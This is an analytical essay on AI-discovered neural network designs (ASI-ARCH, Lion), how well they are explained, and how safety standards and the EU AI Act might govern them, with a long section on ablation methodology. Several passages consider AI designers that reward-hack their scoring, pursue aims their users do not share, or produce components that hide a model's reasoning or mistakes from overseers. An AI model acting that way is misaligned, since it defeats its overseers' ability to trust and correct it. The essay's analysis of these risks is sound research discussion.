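AI systems may produce designs faster than people can explain them. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter (2026) fears that discoveries will be lost in more AI output than any human institution can read. He was writing about science in general, but neural network research has already produced a good example.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system made of several language-model agents. One agent proposes an architecture, explains the motivation for it and writes the code. Others train the resulting network, fix errors in the code, analyse the results and store the findings for the next round. Xu and colleagues applied the system to linear attention, a family of substitutes for the Transformer's attention layers that need less computation because the amount grows only in proportion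 to the length of the text. The system started from DeltaNet, a human design.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on small networks of 20 million parameters. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet and passed the system's other filters. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters and judged 105 to be state of the art. They trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five averaged 0.97 points above DeltaNet across 14 accuracy tests. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 points above DeltaNet. Another of the five scored lower than Mamba2.

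Xu and colleagues published the code for all 105 architectures, so a description of each one exists. They describe only the five finalists in prose, in a sentence or two each. For the rest, they list a name, such as "FusionGate-MS3E-Hybrid", with training losses and average test scores. The motivations that the system wrote are rationales, and none of the 105 designs came with a tested explanation. To work out why a design did well, one agent compared it with close relatives that differed in a few components. Xu and colleagues say that this approximates an ablation study, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the change, without extra training runs. But when relatives differ in several components, the comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

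The system also discarded any design whose training loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network was seeing the words it was meant to predict. That assumption is probably right nearly every time, but the rule meant that nobody looked into the most surprising results. Searches on this scale encourage that kind of shortcut.

The problem is smaller than the number 105 makes it look, because the winning designs share many ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. It traced about half of them to a library of human research papers that the design system consulted, and 38% to the system's own earlier experiments. It classed 10% as original, and only 6.6% among the 105 winners. The winners mostly combine gates and convolutions, which researchers have long known about. All five finalists send information along several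 parallel paths and adjust the mixture to the input. A good explanation of why that helps would apply to many of the 105 designs.

Some evidence suggests that such an explanation exists. The system condensed the 105 designs into general rules and applied them to three other architectures. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points on GLA, 0.35 on Mamba2 and 0.14 on HGRN2. Each figure is for a single selected variant, so the two small gains are weak evidence, but the GLA result suggests that the rules capture something that isn't specific to DeltaNet.

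Designs that nobody uses don't need explanations. There would be too many candidates to require a tested explanation for every one, but engineers adopt few of the candidates they read about. Even so, AI can find designs much faster than researchers can explain them. Three years passed before anyone seriously tested the explanation for batch normalization, while the whole ASI-ARCH project took about 20,000 GPU hours. More testing would be a better way than an explanation to catch candidates that did well by luck.

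### Knowledge that nobody carries

A person who invents a component usually knows things about it that the published paper leaves out, such as which versions failed and which settings are fragile. When a language model invents one, nobody has that knowledge. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) makes a broader version of this point about mathematics. He distinguishes a proof, which a machine can now produce, from understanding, a capacity that people build over years of training. He argues that every complicated system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee, and that somebody then has to be able to trace the failure.

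One of his examples is a small network that researchers trained to do modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. When they analyzed it, they found that it had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, using a mathematical technique called the Fourier transform. They could decode the network only because they already knew what a Fourier transform looked like.

Park's main example is an OpenAI model's disproof, in May 2026, of a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that checked the proof and put it into a form that other mathematicians could use. They understood the proof although none of them had discovered it. Park concludes that countries should keep paying to train such people, which seems right. But the example also shows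 that understanding can come after discovery and from someone other than the discoverer.

But a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, and an expert who follows every step knows why the result is true. The mathematicians had those reasons to translate, whereas ASI-ARCH's code for a new attention layer doesn't contain the reasons the layer works.

The discoverer's private knowledge may also matter less than it seems. ASI-ARCH logged every completed experiment, including the failures that human researchers seldom publish, so a reader of the log could recover much of what an inventor would remember. Inventors also change jobs and forget things. The more serious loss is probably the understanding people gain by doing the work, because someone who has spent months getting a method to train properly is better able to notice when it goes wrong.

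### How people came to understand Lion

Lion is the best evidence that people can come to understand a machine-found design. Chen and colleagues at Google limited their search to programs built from 45 common mathematical functions. When they generated more than two million programs at random instead of improving AdamW step by step, the best one was still much worse than AdamW. Each test took less than 20 minutes on one chip.

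In many runs, programs kept improving on these small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on tasks ten and then a hundred times larger. They intended to use the winning program on tasks more than ten thousand times larger than the original ones.

They then simplified the winning program, partly by hand. Dropping the arcsine and a step that capped large gradients did no harm. The hyperbolic cosine had never done anything, because the program overwrote its result before using it. Three other statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which leaves only the number's sign. That left two odd averaging steps. Write $g$ for the current gradient and $v$ for the stored average, and round the constants to 0.9 and 1.1. The program computed

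$$m = 0.9v + 0.1g, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = 1.1m - 0.1g = 0.99v + 0.01g$$

The strange constant above 1 was part of a roundabout way of computing an ordinary running average. This average changes slowly because each new gradient contributes only 1%, but the update uses the sign of $m$, in which the newest gradient counts for 10%. To test whether this arrangement mattered, Chen and colleagues used a single average for both purposes. The accuracy of a small image model fell from 79.46% to about 78.2%, below the 78.89% it reached with AdamW.

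This work produced a clear description and showed that both averages were necessary. As a rationale for the rest of the design, Chen and colleagues suggested that keeping only the sign adds noise to the updates, which helps a network generalize instead of fitting its training data too closely. A larger image model trained with Lion did make more errors on its training data than one trained with AdamW, while scoring about two points higher on new images. Other causes could have produced the same pattern, so the rationale was about as well supported as internal covariate shift had been in 2015.

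The theory came eight months after Lion. In October 2023 a group at the University of Texas at Austin, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, asked what problem the optimizer was solving. A random search comes with no guarantee that its product solves any well-defined problem. They proved that Lion minimizes the loss while keeping every weight within a fixed bound:

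$$\min_w \mathcal{L}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards zero. The bound follows from Lion's update rule. The sign function never moves a weight by more than the learning rate $\eta$, while the pull towards zero gets stronger as the weight grows. For any weight outside the bound, as long as $\eta\lambda$ is less than 1,

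$$|w_i^{\text{new}}| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \le (1 - \eta\lambda)\left(|w_i| - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

so the excess shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. It was harder to prove that Lion makes progress once the weights are inside, because the loss need not fall steadily. The Texas group constructed another quantity, which combines the loss with the running average of gradients, and proved that it never rises in an idealized version of Lion with infinitely small steps. They admit that they found it by working backwards from known inequalities, with some guesswork.

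The theory predicts that with $\lambda$ set to 10, every weight should end up between −0.1 and 0.1, and in an image network trained on CIFAR-10 this happened within about 200 steps. With $\lambda$ at 20 the weights settled between −0.05 and 0.05, and with no pull they kept growing. The theory also implies that a stronger pull should not raise the final training loss until the bound becomes tight enough to exclude the best solution. In the group's experiments the loss began to rise only when $\lambda$ passed 0.56. This is a tested explanation of what the pull towards zero does in Lion, but it doesn't explain why solving this problem should produce better models than AdamW does, or why discarding the size of the gradient helps.

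Others built on the result. Dong, Li and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION*, proved how fast the optimizer approaches a solution. Their measure of the remaining gradient falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d}/K^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $K$ the number of steps, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. Their experiments suggest that this matches the best rate theory allows. *Lions and Muons* (2025) cites eight papers that try to improve or explain Lion. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) uses the theory that the Texas group developed to explain Lion, a machine-found design, to explain Muon, an optimizer that people designed. It shows that Muon also enforces a bound, in this case on how far a matrix of weights can stretch its input.

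Lion therefore had a partial explanation sooner than batch normalization did, which counts against the idea that designs found by machines are harder to understand. But Lion was a favourable case, because its discoverers had restricted the search to readable programs and simplified the winner, and it then became well known enough to attract theorists. Few of ASI-ARCH's 105 architectures are likely to get so much attention. Reports of less prominent searches may offer only a rationale, as *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) does. Its search also produced updates based on the sign of the gradient, and switched off one of Adam's standard corrections. The paper suggests that the correction may duplicate the effect of gradually increasing the learning rate, but goes no further.

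### Designers that may be unreliable

Lion came from random edits, which have no aims, so it doesn't address the worry that an AI designer might be unreliable or might want something that its users don't. That worry does apply to a language model that proposes designs, argues for them and judges them. In ASI-ARCH, a third of every design's score came from a language model's judgement of qualities such as elegance, novelty and efficiency. Xu and colleagues made further improvements in loss and accuracy count for less and less, so after about 900 experiments the model's judgement had more influence on which designs survived. Nothing suggests that this did any harm, but a reader of the final list can't tell how much of it reflects performance.

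Xu and colleagues also knew that their scoring might encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The rule against suspiciously low losses was one defence. An unreliable designer can do damage without any secret plans if it is good at satisfying an imperfect test.

Hill's argument matters most here, but it is about what opaque systems could do. He cites no case of an AI system putting something harmful into a design. The stakes would be higher for agents that design ways to align other models, such as the automated alignment researchers (AARs) that have worked on training strong models under weaker supervisors.

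People can question a human inventor, and *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) explains why that might matter. Peters disputes the claim that people are no more transparent than opaque AI. He accepts that people often invent reasons after the fact. In one study, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and most participants justified a choice they had not made. But Peters argues that giving a reason also commits a person to it. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will tend to apply that rule to the next applicant, so her stated reasons become a better guide to what she does. Software that explains an opaque model has no such effect on the model.

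Holding people to their explanations works better for decisions than for designs. Committing to an explanation may make an inventor more consistent, but it can't change how the invention works. Anyone could have questioned Ioffe and Szegedy about batch normalization, and they would presumably have answered that it reduced internal covariate shift. Questioning an inventor is more useful for finding out how many versions they tried, which results they left out and who chose the comparisons. A person who lies about this also has a reputation to lose. People could find some of the same information in an AI system's logs, and whether they can trust the accounts that AI systems write of their own research methods is partly an empirical question.

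So an unreliable designer is mainly a reason for someone else to repeat the tests. An explanation would add something to those tests if the design might behave differently in untested conditions. That risk depends a good deal on the design, since ten lines of arithmetic leave much less room for unwelcome surprises than a million training examples.

### Designs that spread

One design can also end up in every later model, and all of them may inherit its flaws. Human tricks such as SwiGLU spread in the same way, so wide adoption alone doesn't justify a separate rule for AI. There would be a stronger reason if many companies came to rely on the same few AI systems for new designs, because copies of one system might all make a mistake that inventors working separately would not all make. Whether this will happen is a guess.

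Widely used designs attract scrutiny. Because so many engineers were using SwiGLU, they discovered that it could destabilize training at low precision, and theorists studied Lion for a similar reason. But outsiders can only scrutinize designs they know about. A company could use an unexplained component in one private model after another for years without anyone else being able to study it.

### Intellectual debt

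Some people instead conclude from the history of tricks that the field should have asked for more explanation all along, and that the standard should rise for human and AI designs alike. Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, made the best-known argument for this view in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), published in *The New Yorker*, and *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) sets it out more fully. People take on intellectual debt when they use an answer before they know why it works. The explanation may come later, as it did for aspirin after almost a century, or never.

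Zittrain modelled the idea on technical debt, which builds up when engineers make quick changes to a system and leave it harder to understand. In 2012, for example, the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine update to its payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments for days. Zittrain sees the Boeing crashes the same way, as the result of a series of small changes that each made the next one necessary, while Günther and Kasirzadeh see one bad design choice. Boeing put more powerful engines on an old airframe, and because the engines tended to push the nose up, it wrote software to push the nose down again. Pilots were expected to cope if the software went wrong.

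Zittrain sees much of the danger in how unexplained parts interact. In his simplest example, two Amazon booksellers were selling a book about the genetics of flies. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other's software set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Either rule makes sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each time both programs updated, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. Neither program used machine learning, and a person who saw both rules could have quickly predicted the result.

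He similarly argues that as more drugs with unknown mechanisms come into use, the number of tests needed to rule out harmful interactions grows exponentially. The same is true of training recipes, where twenty unexplained components can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. Engineers can't test them all, but someone who knows how the components work can often tell which combinations to worry about.

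Zittrain's examples are finished products, and he doesn't discuss optimizers or activation functions. But training components also interact, and people usually discover these interactions by measurement. Chen and colleagues found that Lion worked best with batches of 4,096 images, compared with 256 for AdamW, and that Lion's advantage shrank when they heavily distorted the training images. Xu and colleagues saw only small gains when they applied ASI-ARCH's rules to Mamba2 and HGRN2. They suggested that the additions might duplicate or conflict with mechanisms already in those architectures.

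A company that uses one fixed recipe can test it as a whole, without testing every combination of tricks. But recipes change with almost every new model, and a test of last year's recipe is weaker evidence about this year's. The absence of any known disaster is also limited evidence, because it comes from a period when people added tricks more slowly than AI systems now can.

Zittrain accepts the use of unexplained answers, and he thinks only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He wants a public balance sheet that records where people rely on answers they can't explain, so that researchers know which gaps to fill. SwiGLU and Lion would both appear on it, though Lion's entry might be shorter. He also wants companies to deposit important hidden algorithms and data where academics could study them. He thinks explanations are more urgent when the stakes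 are higher. Nobody needs a theory of why an AI-written pizza recipe tastes good, but he thinks people should look for one when an AI system makes predictions about their health.

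## The case for setting the standard by component

An engineer who picks a bad activation function usually finds out quickly, because the loss stops falling or the network does worse on new examples. In reinforcement learning, a bad reward (the score a model is trained to raise) can go unnoticed for much longer. If the reward favours answers that merely sound convincing, the model's scores can go up while its answers get worse. Defenders of the component-based view would decide how much explanation to require based on what a component can affect and how visible its failure would be. They would apply the same rule whether a person or an AI found the component.

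This responds directly to the charge of a double standard. The rule also covers old designs, so a reward that people wrote years ago and never explained would now need an explanation, which the same-standard view doesn't require.

In practice, the rule could still affect AI systems more than human researchers. For example, much of what automated alignment researchers find is likely to affect what other models pursue. But a human team doing the same work would have to meet the same standard.

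Training data from an unreliable designer is a harder case. A million examples from an AI system that might have aims of its own probably deserve a closer look than a million from trusted colleagues, even if both sets serve the same purpose. Independent repetition of the tests is less reassuring when no test can cover the whole dataset, so the designer's identity may still matter.

### Software of unknown provenance

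Safety engineers have long had to decide how much they need to know about parts they did not make. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62304, a standard for medical-device software, in 2006 and amended it in 2015. According to LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304*, a review confirmed it in 2023. Its rules for "software of unknown provenance" cover ready-made components not written for a medical device and older components without adequate development records.

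Such software can be very good. According to MedDeviceGuide, a trade site, the Linux kernel and the PostgreSQL database are among the most thoroughly tested software in existence, yet both count as unknown. A device manufacturer that uses them can't produce the development records that the standard requires for its own code, but is still responsible for the safety of the whole device.

How much the manufacturer must do depends on the worst harm that the software could contribute to:

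| Class | Possible harm | Main duties for software of unknown provenance |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Record its name, maker and version, and plan how to handle updates and bug fixes |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also specify what it must do and what it needs to run, and review its published faults if its failure could endanger someone |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also identify any separation between parts that safety depends on, and show that it works |

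IEC's 2015 amendment, *Medical device software*, made this classification more risk-based. Manufacturers can now consider safeguards outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on a dose. The rules for class C apply until a manufacturer assigns a class.

Even in class C, the manufacturer doesn't have to explain how the outside component works internally. The manufacturer does have to know what it needs from the component, which faults others have found, and what could happen to a patient if the component failed. It has to check these again when circumstances change, because a new version, for example, may have new faults.

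In this standard, provenance is mostly a matter of records, so a design from a fully logged automated search could be better documented than one from an engineer's hunch. The comparison with tricks is limited, though, because the people who maintain the Linux kernel understand it and can repair it. The device manufacturer lacks only records of others' work. With SwiGLU, there is no accepted explanation that records could contain.

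The amendment also added rules for legacy software, meaning software designed before the current version of the standard. A manufacturer can keep such software if it reviews problems reported from use, compares its records with what the standard requires, and documents why continued use is justified. A component-based rule could treat existing tricks the same way, so engineers could keep using them before anyone had explained them.

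### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when pressure gets too high. It lets engineers rely on a component's record in service instead of evidence about how its makers developed it. Engineers don't always want to write a safety function from scratch, as IEC (2016) acknowledges in a specification on reusing software.

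The standard has four safety integrity levels, known as SILs. For systems that work continuously, each level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures. Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $\lambda$, engineers need a record long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

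$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure needed to show the lowest rate in the range |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion |

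A component is only one part of a safety function. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, this may be why the standard takes its figures from the bottom of each range, which leaves nine-tenths of the permitted failures for the other parts. At SIL 2, the engineers would need to run about 3,400 units for a year without a dangerous failure.

A component's operating hours qualify it for the allowance only if the operating history is documented, the earlier conditions match the new ones, the design did not change significantly during that period, and somebody recorded, classified and investigated the failures. The allowance therefore lapses when engineers substantially redesign the component or move it to a different setting, unless they supply new evidence.

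For hardware, the standard has a related allowance called Route 2H. Engineers normally have to show that a large enough share of a component's possible failures would be safe or detected. O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* explains that they can skip this if there is adequate failure data from users and the system also has enough redundancy to cover for the component if it fails.

SwiGLU would probably not qualify as proven in use, even though widely used language models have included it for years. New models differ from old ones in size, training data and other components, and nobody collects failure reports on activation functions. A new component found by AI would also fail, because it would have no history of use. Under this rule, a trick found by people would have an advantage only if someone had kept a proper record of its failures.

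Service records also leave out failures that nobody notices. A component that made a model better at hiding its mistakes could have an excellent record over billions of hours. Under the component-based view, the standard therefore depends on how visible a failure would be as well as how much harm it could do. Where failures are easy to see, a long record can reasonably substitute for an explanation.

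### The European duty to give reasons

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing law to a legibility requirement. *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose AI models must document, such as "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The European Commission's *Annex IV* page has the same wording for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Neither annex distinguishes choices people made from choices an AI system made.

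The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to document models that were on the market before the duty began. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Companies that offer such a model in the EU must comply even if they are based elsewhere.

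The duty for high-risk systems does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation left the wording about design choices unchanged but let smaller companies submit their documentation on a simplified form.

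The public doesn't see any of these reasons. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires providers of general-purpose models to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and requires officials to keep it confidential. Providers of open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights and information about the architecture, unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

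Providers can meet the duty by following a voluntary code of practice, whose *Model Documentation Form* recommends about 20 words on the architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on how and why the provider made its key training choices. Companies that build products on the model don't receive the explanation of those choices. The form's sample description of a training process states that the model uses the Adam optimizer but gives no reason for choosing it.

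An honest entry for SwiGLU might state that the company chose it because it gave a lower loss than ReLU at the same size, that there is no accepted explanation for this, and that the company assumes the advantage holds for its own model. This would probably be enough, because a better score is a reason for choosing a component even if it doesn't explain why the component works. A 2015 entry for batch normalization would have looked more complete but been less accurate. Unlike the rule for US drug labels, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to state that an explanation is missing.

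The Commission's guidelines also leave a gap by basing documentation duties on the amount of computation rather than the component changed. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A short round of training with a new reward could change how the model behaves and still fall far below that threshold, while training with a new optimizer could exceed it without affecting safety.

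Enforcement has just begun. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. The EU's technology commissioner said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Officials may not yet have asked anyone to justify using a particular optimizer.

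US state laws take a different approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires developers to give reasons for their key design choices.

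### Three questions for sorting components

The AI Act makes some of its duties depend on the risk of the whole model, but a component-based rule would also have to sort the parts. Reviewers could ask three questions about each one:

1. Can it change what the model is trained to pursue?
2. Can it change what overseers can see of the model's reasoning and actions?
3. Can it change whether tests reflect how the model behaves in real use?

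Rewards and training data can change what a model pursues. An architecture that lets a model work through a problem without writing down its steps can change what overseers see. A memory that keeps growing after release, or training on tasks that closely resemble the tests, can make earlier tests a poor guide to later behaviour. An activation function would normally have none of these effects.

If all three answers are no, a description and good test results should be enough. If any answer is yes, the component would need a tested explanation of the relevant effect, but not of its other effects. For a new memory mechanism, reviewers would need to know what it stores, whether people can read it and how it changes the model's behaviour over time. They would not need to know why it also improves scores on mathematics problems.

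To judge whether a component has changed what a model pursues, reviewers also need to know what its developer wanted it to pursue. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, signatories to the European code commit to describing the principles a model should follow, how it should weigh conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse to help with. Reviewers could train a model with and without a new reward and compare both versions against that description.

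The July 2026 regulation defines a product's "safety component" on similar grounds. A part qualifies if its purpose is to protect health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system that only optimizes performance or adds convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Under this definition, which wasn't written for training recipes, a company can't escape the rules just by calling a dangerous part a convenience.

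Sorting components also takes some understanding of them. Reviewers can't be confident that a component is unable to affect a model's goals without at least a rough idea of how it works, and they may not have one for a trick. IEC 62304 handles this problem sensibly by defaulting to class C. A similar rule for AI would put a new component in the most demanding group until someone gave good grounds for moving it. Establishing those grounds might take only an afternoon for ten lines of arithmetic that closely resemble methods with a long history.

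### Parts that do not separate cleanly

The main objection to the component-based view is that the parts of a neural network don't separate cleanly. IEC 62304 lets one part of a system have a lower safety class than the whole, but only if the manufacturer can justify treating it separately, for example because the critical code runs on a separate processor. Training a network creates no such separation, because it adjusts all the weights together and a change in one component can alter what every other part learns.

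The known interactions, such as those between batch normalization and the learning rate, mostly affect speed and accuracy, but others could affect safety. Suppose a reward has a flaw that a model could exploit only through an unusual strategy. A weak optimizer might never lead the model to that strategy, while a better one might do so within a day. The better optimizer would then have changed what the model learned to pursue, even though its formula does not mention goals. A reviewer who looked only at the optimizer would probably have answered no to all three questions.

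If any component can affect any property of the model, every component might belong in the group with the strictest standard. The component-based view would then require people to explain everything, including most of what they have already built.

Defenders of a component-based standard can answer that components differ greatly in how strongly they affect what a model pursues. A reward is meant to affect this and does so in every recipe that uses it, while an optimizer does so only in combination with something else. The standard could also classify each component within a particular recipe and require a new review when the recipe changes, much as a proven-in-use claim lapses after a redesign. Reviewing every combination would be a lot of work, so reviewers would have to concentrate on those that looked most dangerous and rely on tests of the finished model for the rest.

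The objection rules out a permanent list of harmless components, but it is a much weaker reason to worry as much about an activation function as about a reward.

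## What an ablation study shows and what it leaves out

Anyone who wants to sort components by what they can affect needs a way to measure their effects. The usual one is an ablation study, as Rahimi and his colleagues recommended. Let $N$ stand for all the components of a recipe and $S(N)$ for the score of a model trained with it. The measured effect of component $i$ is the score with everything minus the score with everything except $i$:

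$$\Delta_i = S(N) - S(N \setminus \{i\})$$

### How to run one

In an ablation study, researchers train a model with the full recipe as a baseline, then remove one component, train a new model from the start and compare the scores. The network would not work without some components, so researchers replace these instead of just deleting them, and the result depends on the replacement. For example, in Shazeer's experiments, SwiGLU looked clearly better than ReLU but not clearly better than GEGLU, a similar activation function.

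The remaining settings may need retuning after a component is removed, since a learning rate that suits the full recipe may not suit the reduced one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed how much tuning can matter in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They took a training recipe that many papers had copied from GPT-3 and changed only AdamW's learning rate, and a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. A paper that carefully tuned its new optimizer but left AdamW at the copied setting could therefore have reported that the new optimizer was twice as fast when it was no better. Giving both optimizers the same settings isn't fair either, because they can need different ones. In the same experiments, Lion worked best with a weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

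Two runs of the same recipe also give slightly different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Researchers repeat each run with several seeds, the numbers that fix those random choices, to measure the differences. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model three times. Its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, and they concluded that a claimed gain of less than about half a point could be luck. A lucky result becomes more likely when researchers try many changes. If 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

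### When two parts share a gain

Even a well-run ablation can mislead if components affect each other. Suppose a recipe scores 70 without parts A and B, and 74 with both. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 70 | 70 |
| A only | 74 | 70 |
| B only | 74 | 70 |
| A and B | 74 | 74 |
| Measured effect of A | 74 − 74 = 0 | 74 − 70 = 4 |
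| Measured effect of B | 74 − 74 = 0 | 74 − 70 = 4 |

If either A or B is enough to produce the 4-point gain, removing just one doesn't lower the score because the other still supplies the whole gain. Both look useless, and an engineer who deleted both on that evidence would lose 4 points. If the gain needs both parts, removing either one loses all 4 points, so each gets credit for 4 and the credits add up to twice the real gain.

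Researchers can also add each part on its own to the bare recipe, but this produces the opposite errors. A and B each get credit for 4 points when either is enough, and for none when both are needed. Averaging the results of the two methods gives each part 2 points in both cases. These scores add up to the correct total, but they no longer show whether a part is redundant or essential.

Testing every combination of parts would show how they interact. With ten parts, that takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ training runs, or 5,120 with five seeds each, while removing one part at a time takes 11. A compromise is to remove each part and each pair of parts in turn. This takes 56 runs and would resolve both cases in the table, but it could miss effects that involve three or more parts. Automation makes larger ablations more practical, and automated alignment researchers already run them, but nobody can afford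 56 training runs of a frontier model.

### Where PPO's advantage came from

In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt complained that papers too often proposed many changes at once without ablating them properly, even though sometimes only one of the changes had improved the results. They thought peer review encouraged this by rewarding technical novelty. In some cases the gain came from careful tuning, and readers would have learned more from a description of the tuning.

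Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found a striking example in reinforcement learning. They studied two popular methods for training an agent by trial and error. Both methods try to keep each update small, since the agent's past experience is a poor guide to behaviour very different from its own. The older one, TRPO, sets a limit on how far the probabilities of the agent's actions may move. Its successor, PPO, uses a cheaper device called clipping. It computes the ratio between the new and old probabilities of taking action $a$ in situation $s$,

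$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

and stops rewarding changes that push the ratio further outside a narrow range around 1. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and researchers widely credited clipping.

But the standard PPO code also contained nine other changes that the original paper mentioned briefly or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and choosing the starting weights differently. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of these changes, with five seeds and a tuned learning rate for each combination. They lacked the computing power to test all nine, which would have meant 512 combinations. Three of the four made a significant difference: rescaling the rewards, changing the starting weights and lowering the learning rate over time.

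They then gave the same kind of extras to TRPO and took them away from PPO. These are the average rewards on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, with at least 80 trained agents behind each figure:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

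Without the extras, the difference between the methods was within the margin of error on two of the three tasks. TRPO did much better than PPO on Humanoid when both used the extras. The effect of the extras also depended on the method and the task. On Walker2d they added 557 points to PPO and 259 to TRPO, while on Humanoid they added 132 to PPO and 444 to TRPO.

A version of PPO with extras but no clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as standard PPO. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that clipping isn't necessary for high performance. That may be a little too strong, because the same version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, about 13% below standard PPO. The version without clipping also used its own selection of extras, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

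They found a better reason to doubt the usual account by checking whether clipping kept the ratio in range, which the reward scores alone would not have shown. Each update begins with the new probabilities equal to the old ones, so $\rho$ is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. A large first step can carry the ratio well past the limit, and in their experiments the ratio repeatedly exceeded it. The average change in behaviour stayed small when they tuned the method well, but that seems to have depended heavily on the extras and the optimizer.

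### Changes that did not transfer

An effect measured in one team's code may not appear in another's. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* tested dozens of proposed improvements by rebuilding them in a single codebase, using models of about 223 million parameters and holding other settings fixed. The researchers repeated the first eighth of each training run five times to measure random variation. Most of the changes didn't help. Most of those that did were minor, like a new activation function, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

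The Evolved Transformer, one of the disappointing designs, came from an automated search. It finished with a loss of 1.863, slightly worse than the plain Transformer's 1.838, and trained more slowly. It did better on a set of language-understanding tasks but much worse at summarizing text.

Holding the settings fixed may have put some designs at a disadvantage. To check, the team tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, while the plain Transformer reached 2.182 in the same number of steps. Retuning therefore closed about 60% of the gap, a large effect for a factor that the main comparison left out, but the plain Transformer still had the lower loss.

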